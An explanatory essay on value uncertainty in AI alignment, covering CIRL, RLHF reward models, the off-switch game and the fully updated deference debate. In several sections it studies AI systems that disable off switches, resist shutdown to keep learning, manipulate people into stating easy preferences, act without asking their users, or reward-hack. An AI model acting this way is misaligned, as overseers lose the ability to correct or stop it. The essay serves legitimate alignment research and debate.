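# Value Uncertainty in AI Alignment and the Problem of Self-Censored Human Data

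## How an AI can be uncertain about human values and learn them

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want them to. In one proposal, called value uncertainty, the AI holds a probability distribution over what people value, instead of one fixed objective, and revises the distribution as it observes what they do and say. Supporters expect such a system to ask before it acts and to accept correction. The proposal's weak point is that it needs human behaviour to be good evidence of human values, and people often show others something different from what they privately prefer.

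The case for making an AI uncertain about its objective starts with how hard objectives are to specify. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the 2016 paper, makes the argument more generally. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell argues that outside artificial settings such as a chessboard, people will almost never specify the objective completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a wrong but fixed objective has reason to resist interference.

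### Utility, and one Bayesian update

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a similar quantity called reward, and an AI that learns about human values usually represents them as a reward function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a single utility function can represent someone's preferences if they satisfy a few conditions, such as never forming a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Real preferences don't satisfy these conditions well. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert points out that people's preferences drift, depend on how a question frames the options, and can form cycles. Most of the methods below still assume a utility function.

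The AI does not know which function represents human values, so it assigns probabilities to several candidates. Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise those probabilities. It needs a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before the new evidence, and a likelihood, which is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis were true. The AI multiplies the two for each hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. These revised probabilities are called the posterior.

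Suppose an assistant has two hypotheses about a user: she wants brief reports (prior 0.6) or detailed ones (prior 0.4). It offers her a short and a long version, and she picks the long one. The assistant assumes that a user who wants detail picks the long version 90% of the time, and that a user who wants brevity picks it 20% of the time. Then

$$P(\text{detail}\mid\text{long})=\frac{0.4\times 0.9}{0.4\times 0.9+0.6\times 0.2}=0.75.$$

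Now suppose the user's manager can see which version she opens, and that a user who wants brevity would then pick the long one 60% of the time to look diligent. The same click now gives a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.36) = 0.5 that she wants the long version. An assistant that kept the 20% figure would get 0.75 instead, and it couldn't detect the error from the calculation alone.

### From watching people to playing a game with them

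Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring from someone's behaviour which reward function they are maximising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for it and identified a difficulty they called degeneracy, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since no action is better than any other. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the candidates, picking a reward function that separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives as widely as possible. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions, which is a simple form of value uncertainty.

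Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in IRL as a route to alignment. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that adopted a human's reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for the human. The second is that IRL assumes the human acts efficiently, as if no robot were there. But someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee would do better to slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are.

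Their remedy is the assistance game, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Formally it is a tuple

$$M=\langle S,\{A^{H},A^{R}\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle$$

with these parts:

- $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A^{H}$ and $A^{R}$ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
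- $\Theta$ is the set of possible values of a reward parameter $\theta$, which only the human observes.
- $R(s,a^{H},a^{R};\theta)$ is the reward, and both players receive the same one.
- $P_0$ is the prior over the starting state and $\theta$, which both players know, and $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards.

At each step both players see the state, act, collect the shared reward and see what the other did. The robot tries to maximise this reward, which depends on $\theta$, without knowing $\theta$. It learns about $\theta$ from the human's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players do just as well if the robot acts only on the current state and its posterior over $\theta$, rather than on the full history.

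"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person does better by considering what the robot will learn from her actions. She and the robot make paperclips, each worth $\theta$, and staples, each worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. She first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.52$, and the robot initially treats every value of $\theta$ as equally likely. Working alone, she would make two paperclips (worth 1.04) rather than one of each (worth 1). But a robot that expects people to act as if alone would infer from two paperclips only that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

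So even in a fully cooperative game, people who know that an AI is learning from them have a reason to act differently from how they would act unobserved. This does no harm here, because both players want the same thing and the robot can take the teaching into account, but it means the robot cannot interpret an action in isolation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows formally that the change in the robot's belief depends on the human's entire policy, meaning her rule for what to do under each possible $\theta$, because that rule determines the likelihood of each action. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the game as a signalling game, where the human's private type is her utility function, her message is a set of stated preferences, and both players know all the parameters of the model. A deployed AI does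 not know these parameters and must guess the human's rule.

Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* turns the same idea into three principles for developers: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour."

The third principle matters most here because uncertainty about an objective changes what an AI does only when more evidence may arrive, and in this scheme the evidence is what people do. Russell grants that if nothing can ever resolve the uncertainty, the AI can average over its hypotheses and pursue the average as though it were a definite goal. The result that an uncertain robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off also depends on this evidence. If people's behaviour is misleading, a machine can satisfy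 the first two principles and still settle on the wrong preferences.

### The two usual likelihoods

A robot could assume that people always choose what is best for them, but then a single slip would rule out the true hypothesis for good. Most work on reward learning assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, under which people choose better options more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this model throughout. In its simplest form it is

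$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r(c')}},$$

where $C$ is the set of options, $r(c)$ is the reward of what option $c$ leads to, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Take two options one unit of reward apart. At $\beta=0$ the choice is a coin flip, at $\beta=1$ the person picks the better option 73% of the time, and at $\beta=5$ more than 99% of the time. Each observed choice then updates the distribution over reward functions by Bayes' rule, exactly as in the example of the two reports.

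Jeon and colleagues show that the formula covers more than explicit choices. A demonstration is a choice among all the ways the person could have done the task. Switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it now and letting it carry on. In such cases the designer has to supply the set of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. Social pressure can cause a wrong guess, because a rater who feels that she cannot be seen to pick a certain answer has fewer options than the designer thinks.

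For comparisons between two items the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad\text{where}\quad\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two items, and the left side is the probability that a person picks A. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta=1$, after dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. If 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting difference is $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85 in favour of A.

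Both formulas are reporting models, meaning assumed rules for the probability of each report given each private preference. A full reporting model would also depend on the audience, which neither formula includes. Both formulas allow for error, but whenever $\beta$ is above zero, the option a person likes best is still the one she is most likely to pick, so mistakes average out as data accumulate. Suppose that 60 of the 100 raters privately prefer B, but enough of them pick A to bring its total to 70, because picking B would look bad. Bradley-Terry still returns 0.85 in favour of A, and another ten thousand raters of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

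Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a philosophical version of this complaint about IRL, assistance games and training on human feedback. A person who picks A over B may be acting on a deep ethical commitment or a whim, conforming, misunderstanding the options, or trying to steer what the AI does later. The recorded choice is identical in every case, and Spizzirri concludes that no amount of further behavioural data resolves the ambiguity. The argument is strongest for the step from what people choose to what they ought to choose. Whether data can separate conformity from conviction seems to be a more ordinary question of which data someone collects and under which conditions.

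### What RLHF keeps and what it drops

Developers of language models mostly use another method to learn from people, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of its answers and use them to train a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores higher. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the early template, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

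The fitting step minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the data, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one she rejected. This is Bradley-Terry again. The last step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model $\pi$ has drifted from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets the price of drifting.

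RLHF therefore makes the same assumption about human reports as a Bayesian learner with a Bradley-Terry likelihood, but it doesn't keep a probability distribution over reward functions. The fit keeps the one reward function that makes the observed comparisons most probable and discards the others, including any that explain the data nearly as well. The reinforcement learning step then treats that function as the goal. This is close to Russell's standard model, with a learned objective in place of a handwritten one, although developers repeat the process with fresh data. In the lecture, Lambert calls inverse reinforcement learning "oddly absent from RLHF practice", given how close the two are in concept.

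This leads to over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls. The KL penalty limits this, but it does not represent uncertainty about values. It penalises equally large changes by the same amount, regardless of how much evidence the reward model has for them.

### Methods that keep some of the uncertainty

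A reward ensemble is the simplest repair. Developers train several reward models, for instance from different random starting points, and treat disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single rule for what to do with the disagreement. In its cautious form, it replaces the reward with

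$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\tau}\big],$$

where the average runs over the possible rewards. For large $\tau$ this approaches the plain mean, and for very small $\tau$ it approaches the worst score in the ensemble. In between it is roughly the mean minus a penalty for variance. Say two reward models give one answer scores of 4 and 0, and both give another answer 1.5. The mean favours the disputed answer, 2 to 1.5. At $\tau=1$ the disputed answer is worth only about 0.68, and the other one wins.

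Several 2026 papers build on the same idea. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) has a model write $N$ answers and picks the one with the highest predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times an uncertainty estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) attaches calibrated error ranges to reward scores and gives unreliable scores less influence in training. It reports less reward hacking (the model finding answers that the reward model overrates) across three preference datasets. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods of this kind and describes the uncertainty they capture as coming from limited preference data.

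*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also discounts reward where human annotators disagree. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the tests used small grid worlds and simulated robot-control tasks, with synthetic annotators in place of people. The method assumes that the gap between measured and true reward is large only where the models or the annotators disagree. Self-censorship can break that assumption. If annotators all hide the same opinion, their reports agree, so the method would give those reports the most weight where they are most misleading.

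Ensembles can also miss errors that their members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble can mitigate reward hacking when its members are unbiased, but adds that members often come from the same base model and can share its errors. Using more varied base models might help, but it wouldn't correct a bias in the comparisons themselves, since every member learns from them.

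It is hard to tell how much of this has reached the large models, because leading developers do not publish full training recipes. The published recipes contain little of it. Lambert's book (29 November 2026) describes the training of DeepSeek R1, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, among others. The stages are supervised training, a great deal of reinforcement learning (much of it on tasks with checkable answers) and, in the newer recipes, a final step that merges several specialist models into one. Preference reward models are still one part of the training; in R1 they are used in the last stage. None of the stages maintains a distribution over what users value. Lambert lists ensembles among possible remedies for over-optimisation, but most implementations rely on the KL penalty.

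Asking the user is the form of value uncertainty closest to everyday products, although a chatbot can ask clarifying questions without representing its uncertainty if raters rewarded such questions in training. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether people want an assistant's behaviour to depend on what it knows about their preferences. Three annotators judged each of 500 dialogues, in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Indonesian, and chose among responses that followed five strategies. For each state of the assistant's knowledge, a small set of strategies received more than 80% of the choices, and the favoured set changed with the state.

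*Vision* (2026) proposes, but does not build, assistants that would separate what they have yet to learn about a user from variation that would persist however long they watched. The user could also correct the assistant's picture of her with short replies such as "only when I am alone". This reply would tell the assistant that a preference depends on who else is present, which neither the Boltzmann nor the Bradley-Terry formula can record.

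## Why an uncertain AI accepts correction, and when it stops

The main argument that an uncertain AI will let people stop it rests on a very small model. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question to one decision. A robot is considering an act whose value to a human is $U$. She knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

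- It can act at once, for instance after disabling its off switch. This is worth $U$.
- It can propose the act and wait. She then either allows the act, which is worth $U$, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

In this game, the robot defers by choosing to wait. It receives the same payoff as the human, so it gains nothing merely by staying on.

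### The incentive to wait

Let $p(U)$ be the chance that she allows an act of value $U$. Waiting is then worth $E[p(U)U]$, because the robot gets $U$ if she allows the act and 0 if she doesn't. Without her, the robot would act if the average value of the act were positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth $\max(E[U],0)$. The incentive to wait is the difference:

$$\Delta=E[p(U)\,U]-\max(E[U],0).$$

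When $E[U]$ is positive, this simplifies to $\Delta=-E[(1-p(U))\,U]$, which is the harm she prevents by blocking bad acts minus the benefit she loses by blocking good ones.

Take a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average, but there is a 31% chance that the act does harm. A rational human allows the act when $U\ge 0$ and blocks it otherwise, so she turns every harmful case into a zero. Waiting for her is worth

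$$E[\max(U,0)]=0.5\,\Phi(0.5)+\varphi(0.5)\approx 0.346+0.352\approx 0.70,$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. The incentive to wait is therefore about 0.20. It equals the 31% chance of harm times the average size of the harm, about 0.64.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. If the human is rational, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both $U>0$ and $U<0$. Even a robot that is 99% sure its act is good gains by waiting, though the gain can be very small. In the example, it falls to 0.04 if the standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1, and to less than 0.01 if the mean is 2 instead of 0.5.

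Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the theorem to the standard result that free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. The robot learns from the human's choice whether $U$ is positive, which is all it needs to know. It gains from waiting only because the human's choice depends on $U$. If lightning hit the switch at random instead, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off.

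The robot must also be uncertain about $U$. If it is sure of $U$ and the human is rational, it is indifferent between waiting for her decision and doing what she would have chosen. If she might make a mistake, a robot that is sure of $U$ does better by deciding without her.

Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who builds a robot for customers with varying preferences, and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that made it wait more and help less, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

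### When the human makes mistakes

A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to introduce a human who is only noisily rational:

$$p(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

In this formula, a larger $\beta$ means more noise, the opposite of its meaning in the Boltzmann formula above. At $\beta=0$ the human is rational, and as $\beta$ grows her choice approaches a coin flip. She errs mostly when little is at stake. In the running example, the incentive to wait is 0.20 at $\beta=0$, about 0.10 at $\beta=0.5$ and exactly 0 at $\beta=1$. If she chooses by coin flip, it is −0.25.

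For a normal belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Theorem 2 splits the incentive into two parts:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[p'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $p'(U)$ is how fast her chance of allowing the act rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her choices track $U$ closely. The second term is what the robot would lose on average if she overruled it at random.

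With a noisy human, waiting for her decision is worthwhile only if $\beta<\sigma^2/(2|\mu|)$. To see why, suppose the robot knows that the act is worth either $+u$ or $-u$. If $\mu$ is positive, the robot favours $+u$ by odds of $e^{2\mu u/\sigma^2}$ to 1. Her pressing the switch is evidence for $-u$ with odds of $e^{u/\beta}$ to 1. Waiting is worthwhile when this evidence is strong enough to reverse the robot's opinion. Halving the robot's standard deviation $\sigma$ cuts the noise it will tolerate to a quarter, so a robot that learns quickly will soon stop deferring to her.

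Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the normal belief and the noise formula. They calculate the value of waiting from five numbers: the probability $q$ that the act is good, its average value if good ($e_+$) and if bad ($e_-$), and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case ($r_+$ and $r_-$). Waiting is worth

$$q\,r_+e_+ +(1-q)(1-r_-)\,e_-.$$

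This is exact if her chance of error depends only on whether the act is good or bad, not on how good or bad it is. With the belief from the running example, and if she errs equally often on good and bad acts, she has to be right at least 78% of the time for the robot to wait.

A robot that is more confident its action is good tolerates fewer human errors before it stops asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, and the assistant treats every value as equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, asking is worth $40.5-41\varepsilon$, so the assistant books without asking once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%.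 Neth lists a noisy channel, self-deception, lying and strategic signalling among the possible causes of a wrong answer, so self-censorship would count too.

This is consistent with the value-of-information theorem, by which free information should never hurt, because, as Neth explains, learning and deferring are different things. An assistant that defers gains the user's answer but gives up the option of ignoring it. At $\varepsilon=0.02$, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book regardless of her answer. The theorem therefore gives the AI a reason to listen, but the AI has a reason to obey only if it expects the human to be right more often than its own best guess.

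Neth also questions whether an AI would always want to learn. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may refuse free information because it might be misleading. An agent that isn't certain it will update correctly may also refuse, and real systems could only approximate exact Bayesian updating because it is so hard to compute. I find the point about misleading answers more serious, because it applies even to an ideal Bayesian. It also brings back a problem that value uncertainty was meant to avoid. Designers who could not write down the right objective now need the right prior, since the prior determines when the AI stops accepting correction.

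In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a learning step to the off-switch game. The human first sends the robot a set of comparisons, and the robot estimates her utility function from them before the game begins. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, robots that kept a probability distribution over her utility function sometimes deferred, while robots that kept only the single most probable function never did. Benavoli and colleagues compare the robots that never deferred to ordinary neural networks, and a reward model in RLHF is also a single best fit. They also prove that the human gains nothing by sending a dishonest message, but in their game nobody else sees the message, so it affects her only through what the robot does with it.

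### When the robot's model is wrong

So far the robot has been right about everything except $U$. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if a programmer has made a mistake. In his main example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. With probability 0.1, the robot's code has a sign error, so it calculates $2+52\theta$ instead.

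The faulty robot always prefers the risky option, because its value appears to be at least 2 whatever $\theta$ is. The human can object, and the robot may correctly infer from her objection that $\theta=1$, but this only makes the risky option look better to the robot. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and she loses 50. These cases lower her expected payoff by 2.5, and she can never gain more than 2 in the others, so her expected payoff from the game is negative. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects more from carrying on than from obeying.

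Carey then tried several repairs:

- If programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands, the human can ask for the safe option and order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This is worth 0.9 to her on average.
- If the robot can avoid the states in which the button works, the problem returns, because a faulty robot will take the detour.
- If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when nothing is wrong, and is useless.
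- If shutting down earns the robot exactly what it would have expected from carrying on, the result turns on trifles. When avoiding the button costs slightly more than not avoiding it, the human is safe, and when it brings a slight gain, she isn't.

Theorem 1 doesn't cover these cases because it requires the robot's beliefs about $U$ to be correct given the evidence. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant to work when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on an error-free prior and reward function. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. He thought such a system was feasible within the assistance-game framework, but he didn't build one.

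A sign error is an extreme case that a careful team would probably catch. A wrong reporting model is harder to catch and can have the same effect, because a robot with the wrong model can take an objection as support for what it was already doing.

### More rounds, costly questions and private information

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) say in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that follow-up work also relaxes the assumptions that the game has a single round and that asking carries no penalty.

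With more rounds, a robot that switches off can't help with later tasks. Suppose the human orders a shutdown because of the current task, and the robot has 30 more tasks after it, each of which it expects to be worth 0.2 to her. In the one-round game, obeying would lose nothing, since her order shows that the act is harmful. Now obeying loses 6 in expected value, unless her order is also evidence against the other tasks. A robot that could ignore the order would drop the current task and go on to the next. This incentive disappears if she can also tell the robot to skip a task and stay on. A full shutdown order then implies that none of the remaining tasks is worth doing, so a robot that trusts her judgement has no reason to resist it.

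That trust is harder to justify over a long horizon, because people misjudge a thirty-step plan more easily than a single step. The robot could ask about each step separately, but then she has to answer thirty questions. In the running example, waiting gains 0.20, so the robot stops asking once a question lowers her utility by more than that. If the standard deviation of its estimate is 0.5, a loss of just over 0.04 is enough. Benavoli and colleagues show that if communicating causes any loss, a robot that is certain of her utility never defers, even if she is fully rational. This failure is milder than resisting shutdown. A robot that skips a question about a minor task may still stop when someone tells it to, and most people wouldn't want an assistant that asked permission before every small step.

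The distinction matters in the wider literature on shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, in which the human communicates a shutdown instruction as well as her preferences, and the robot can block the shutdown. The paper starts with a version in which the robot cannot defer, because this is the usual form of the problem. This version tests whether the robot obeys an instruction it already has, so a robot that rarely asks could still pass.

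Garber and colleagues relaxed a different assumption, that the human knows everything the AI knows. In their example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is written for one of the two, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

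| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user refuses on version 1.0 (where the average outcome is −1) and agrees on version 2.0 (where it is +2), because she can't see which code the AI has. This is worth 1 overall. They do better if the AI runs the code for version 1.0 without asking, since its worst outcome is only −1, and asks before running the other code. When asked, she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and this is worth 7/4, the most they can achieve. An AI that serves her perfectly will therefore sometimes bypass her, even though she is fully rational and they want the same thing.

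Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI's observations add nothing to the human's, the AI can always defer without loss. The original off-switch game is a case of this. If the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, the AI never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always defers to a user who sees only the first digit of her version number. If she sees the full number, it defers on only one of two types of code, though she is better off (4/3 against 1). Letting the AI send the human a message can also make it defer less often, unless it can tell her everything it has observed.

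Some of this depends on close coordination, because in the best arrangement the user can infer from a question which code the AI has. But Garber and colleagues also analysed a user who doesn't make this inference, and found that giving her more information could still make the AI defer less. An AI that reads more and works faster than its user will often have information the user lacks, so these cases are probably common.

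### The argument from fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, in their game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about $U$. They caution that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the running example, waiting for a noisy human with $\beta=0.5$ is worth about 0.60 to the robot. Working out $U$ for itself, perhaps by observing her for longer, would be worth 0.70, minus the value lost by observing.

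Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment, developed a general objection along these lines, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. Step by step, it goes as follows:

1. The designers chose the AI's prior and its reporting model, directly or through training.
2. Once the AI has all the evidence it can get, its probabilities stop changing, and it pursues the average of its remaining hypotheses as a fixed goal.
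3. Judged by that average, a capable AI would achieve more by acting itself than by letting people take over.
4. The AI can collect the evidence while it is running, without giving anyone the power to stop it.
5. The AI can foresee all this. It therefore prefers, even now, to stay on and finish learning rather than let people shut it down.
6. The designers will probably have got the prior or the reporting model wrong, so that the final goal is far from what people value.

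If all six steps hold, the AI resists shutdown exactly when people need to shut it down. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay that includes replies from Russell and Yudkowsky, illustrates this with an AI that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and when its programmers reach for the off switch, it drops the first theory. Guessing between the other two would achieve half of the possible value on average, so letting people switch it off is better if they would achieve more than half by themselves. But the AI has a third option, which the original game leaves out. It can refuse to shut down, find out which theory is right and then pursue it, which would achieve nearly all of the value.

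The example assumes step 6, because none of its three theories is what people want. Much of the disagreement since has been about that assumption.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that an AI that has correctly learned what people value need not defer to them. Switching it off would be a mistake by their own standards, and a good assistant would have no reason to let them make it. Russell extends this to an AI that is slightly wrong. He argues that if its learned utility function still gives people 99.9% of what the true one would, that is "still probably way better than their own unaided efforts".

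Yudkowsky answers that this would solve a different problem. An AI that learns the right values and acts on them is safe, but people still can't correct it, and it would not let them fix any mistake they had made in the learning rule. Using the 99.9% figure also assumes what needs proof, because Russell defines the error by how much value people lose, whereas a designer can control only how accurate the specification is. In Carey's example, a single wrong sign turns a small choice into a loss of 50.

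Another reply is that fully updated deference results from a wrong prior or a wrong model of how people behave, and is not a separate problem. Russell objects that the AI in the paperclip example is certain of something absurd, which could happen only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. If the prior includes the true utility function and the AI reasons well, evidence should lead the AI to that function, and an AI that then declines to be switched off may well be right.

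I think this diagnosis is correct, but it doesn't help people who wanted corrigibility as protection against those errors. Including the truth in the prior isn't enough. Suppose an AI with a broad prior sees ten thousand comparisons like those in the earlier example, where most raters privately preferred answer B but most picked answer A. It will believe that replacing B with A is worth 0.85, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. By the break-even rule, it would wait only for a human whose noise level $\beta$ is below about 0.0003. Although the AI gave the truth a reasonable probability at the start and updated correctly by its own model, it ends up wrong and too confident to ask a human.

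Russell also disputes the step in which the AI stays on to learn. He points out that "do nothing and keep observing" is an act, and that the AI can't be sure people will allow it, since the AI might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. So it should propose this act and wait, as in the off-switch game. He sees no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless. His argument works against an AI that stays on only to learn, but it is weaker against one that expects to act on what it learns. The value of staying on then includes everything the AI could do afterwards, and in a game with many rounds that value can outweigh the human's objection.

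A more modest defence is that uncertainty gives researchers time. Today's systems still have much to learn about human values, and until they learn it, an uncertain AI has reason to ask questions and take correction seriously. Researchers could use this period to improve their models of human behaviour, so that developers always have a prior good enough for the systems they are deploying. MIRI's side objects that a capable AI would look ahead. It can't predict which way its beliefs will change, because it would already have changed them, but it can predict that it will know more later. How long uncertainty keeps an AI open to correction therefore depends on how easily the AI could learn without people's consent, and on how highly it rates their judgement compared with its own.

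Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, criticises Russell's programme more broadly. In his view, finding an update rule that converges on a good goal is only a restatement of the problem of specifying a good goal, and the uncertainty is a distraction. Russell answered a similar charge in the 2022 exchange by arguing that although nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing down an algorithm that finds it is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but said that nobody knows such a rule. This seems to me the best criticism of both Ngo's position and Russell's. Learning is a better approach than writing the objective by hand, but its success depends on a reporting model that researchers don't yet have.

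The argument has changed little in recent versions. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces a restatement from the online resources to MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which lists three ways an AI that learns preferences might go wrong. The AI might remove the machinery that lets people adjust its preferences. It might manipulate people into stating preferences that are easy to satisfy. Or it might work out where its learning will end and ignore people who say they made mistakes along the way, which is fully updated deference. The MIRI researchers also describe trying to balance an AI's goals so that it would be indifferent to its shutdown button. The balance held only for a moment, because after any setback in its work the AI would expect more from pressing the button itself. They report that workshops with mathematicians produced no good solution, but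 that the field has put little effort into the problem.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) presents the off-switch result as conditional on how well calibrated the AI is and whether it can get the same information elsewhere. It also cites a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that doesn't rely on the AI being uncertain about its objective. Thornley would build agents with incomplete preferences. These agents would have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, so they would have no reason to prevent a shutdown, even if they were wrong about what people want.

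## Self-censorship and the other ways feedback can fail to show values

An AI with the wrong model of how people report their preferences can become confident of the wrong preferences, so it matters how those reports go wrong in practice. Self-censorship is one of several ways this happens. Each affects the data differently, and a fix for one can fail to correct another or make it worse.

### Silence and falsification

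A person's private preference is what she would choose or say if no one else could learn of it. She self-censors when she withholds or alters what she would report in private because of how others may react. Someone who skips a question out of boredom isn't self-censoring, since she would skip it in private too.

People can self-censor by staying silent or by reporting a preference they don't hold, which is called preference falsification. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 raters privately prefer answer B to answer A. If they all report honestly, B leads by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, under the Bradley-Terry model. Now suppose 30 of the 60 think it would look bad to pick B. If they skip the question, A gets 40 votes to B's 30 and leads by 0.29. If they pick A instead, A leads by 0.85, as before.

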